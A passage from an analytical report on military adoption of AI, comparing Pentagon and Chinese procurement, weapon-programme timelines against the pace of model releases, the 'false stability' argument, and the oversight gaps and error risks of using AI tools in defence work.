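Even if Michael's saving of 195 hours applied to every such report, the total would be small for a department of some 3 million people. The department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, so it would save about 273,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 150 full-time staff. The saving would be smaller if experts had to spend longer checking the drafts.

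Both claims come from officials who promote the tools, and Rogelberg wrote in June that the quality of the work remained unproven. GAO's October review is independent, but it examined how the Pentagon oversees AI, not whether AI has made the armed forces more effective. The Pentagon could learn more by giving the tools to half of a group of similar teams and having graders compare the results without knowing which teams used AI.

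### What China's military is buying

The public evidence on China is mostly research papers and purchase notices. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

The purchase notices come from the same congressional investigation that examined Chinese models in the American economy. In October 2024 the Chinese military wanted to run models from the company Zhipu on an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system, and in July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range that would support "intelligent attack", according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees identified no live operation in which the military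 had used DeepSeek.

These notices are good evidence that China's military wants general-purpose AI for more than paperwork, but they don't show whether the systems were delivered or worked. American user numbers are also a poor measure of military strength, so neither source shows which country's forces are gaining more from AI.

### Twelve years for a weapon, months for a model

The Pentagon's largest weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). A 12-year programme that delivers its weapon in December 2026 began in 2014, three years before researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 by November. At that rate, it would release about 60 more versions during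 a 12-year programme, though some would be small updates.

A navy doesn't need a new hull for every model if it can replace the software separately. For software, the time a government takes to approve a new model may matter more:

*how far a force's AI lags = its country's lag behind the best model + time to approve a model*

A country with better AI laboratories could still have worse military AI if it takes longer to approve new models. Suppose American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but the United States takes 12 months to approve a model for military use and China takes two. American forces would be using models 12 months behind the best, while Chinese forces would be only nine months behind. At METR's current doubling rate, that three-month difference would let the Chinese forces' models complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the American forces' models could.

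The Pentagon has also tried to speed up weapons development. It created a fast track that should take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. GAO found that this delays delivery because engineers still have to make the technology work. The armed services are now rewriting their rules. In December 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* found that their plans still fell short on developing weapons in repeated small steps and on letting managers make trade-offs between programmes. This was partly because the services hesitated to give those managers full authority, a kind of resistance that Horowitz's theory predicts.

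### The argument about false stability

Pruet and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about AI may have created a "false stability". Scientists disagree about whether AI will soon undermine existing defences, so expensive changes seem premature and governments wait. Deterrence appears to hold, but only because nobody yet knows whether AI will upset it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, described leaders as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

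More information may not be enough to make leaders act. "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap," one unnamed expert told Pruet and colleagues, who want officials to experiment with AI themselves. GenAI.mil lets a very large number of them do so. But an officer who uses a chatbot to draft memos learns little about what thousands of AI agents could do to a rival's codes.

Events in 2026 support only part of the argument. The Pentagon acted quickly on office tools, which are cheap, and the US government sped up its switch to new encryption standards once it knew of a specific danger. The argument fits weapons that are expensive and slow to build better. Even there, it may be reasonable for the Pentagon to keep ordering submarines, since they will probably be able to stay hidden for a long time.

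Waiting can be sensible, because a government that waits may learn which threats are real. But it is safe only if

*time spent waiting + time needed to respond < time until the threat arrives*

Pruet and colleagues argue that it hardly matters whether much more capable AI is two years away or ten, because security institutions change more slowly than that. If a threat is ten years away and a new weapon to counter it takes 12, a government is already two years late. If the government could respond in four years, it could spend almost six gathering evidence before it had to act. Shortening the response time is therefore useful even to officials who doubt the boldest forecasts.

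A government can also prepare several different defences instead of relying on one. Generous and colleagues point out that the United States has developed many weapons it chose not to deploy, and that these don't share the weaknesses of its present deterrent. Keeping such options ready would make it harder for a single discovery to disarm the country. They admit that this could also start a destabilising arms race.

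### The risk of adapting too fast

A government that hurries may spend its money on the wrong technology. The US Army's augmented-reality headset, though not a frontier AI system, shows how such projects can go wrong. According to GAO, three attempts in eight years have still not given soldiers a working capability.

Errors made by unreliable AI tools may do more damage than the money wasted on them. If 500,000 people at the Pentagon each asked ten questions a day and 1% of the answers contained a serious mistake, there would be 50,000 serious mistakes a day. Even if users caught 95% of them, 2,500 a day would go unnoticed.

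The offices that should catch such problems are understaffed. In February 2026 the Pentagon's Responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said none of their requirements matched the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the results. Ten cases are too few to represent the whole department, but the safeguards in question are basic.

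The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office has also had a disruptive reorganisation. It was supposed to tell Congress within 60 days of a 2026 spending law how the changes had affected testing, but had not done so by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO has asked whether Congress should explicitly put fast-track weapons under the office's authority.

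Armed forces can risk moving faster when a mistake is easy to undo. They can withdraw a bad drafting tool in a day, but they may have to keep a bad ship for decades. Yet ordinary office work with a chatbot produced the false report about the Chinese ship, which nearly led to a boarding by armed troops. The Pentagon therefore needs strict rules for acting on an AI's answer, even when it lets staff experiment freely with the tool.
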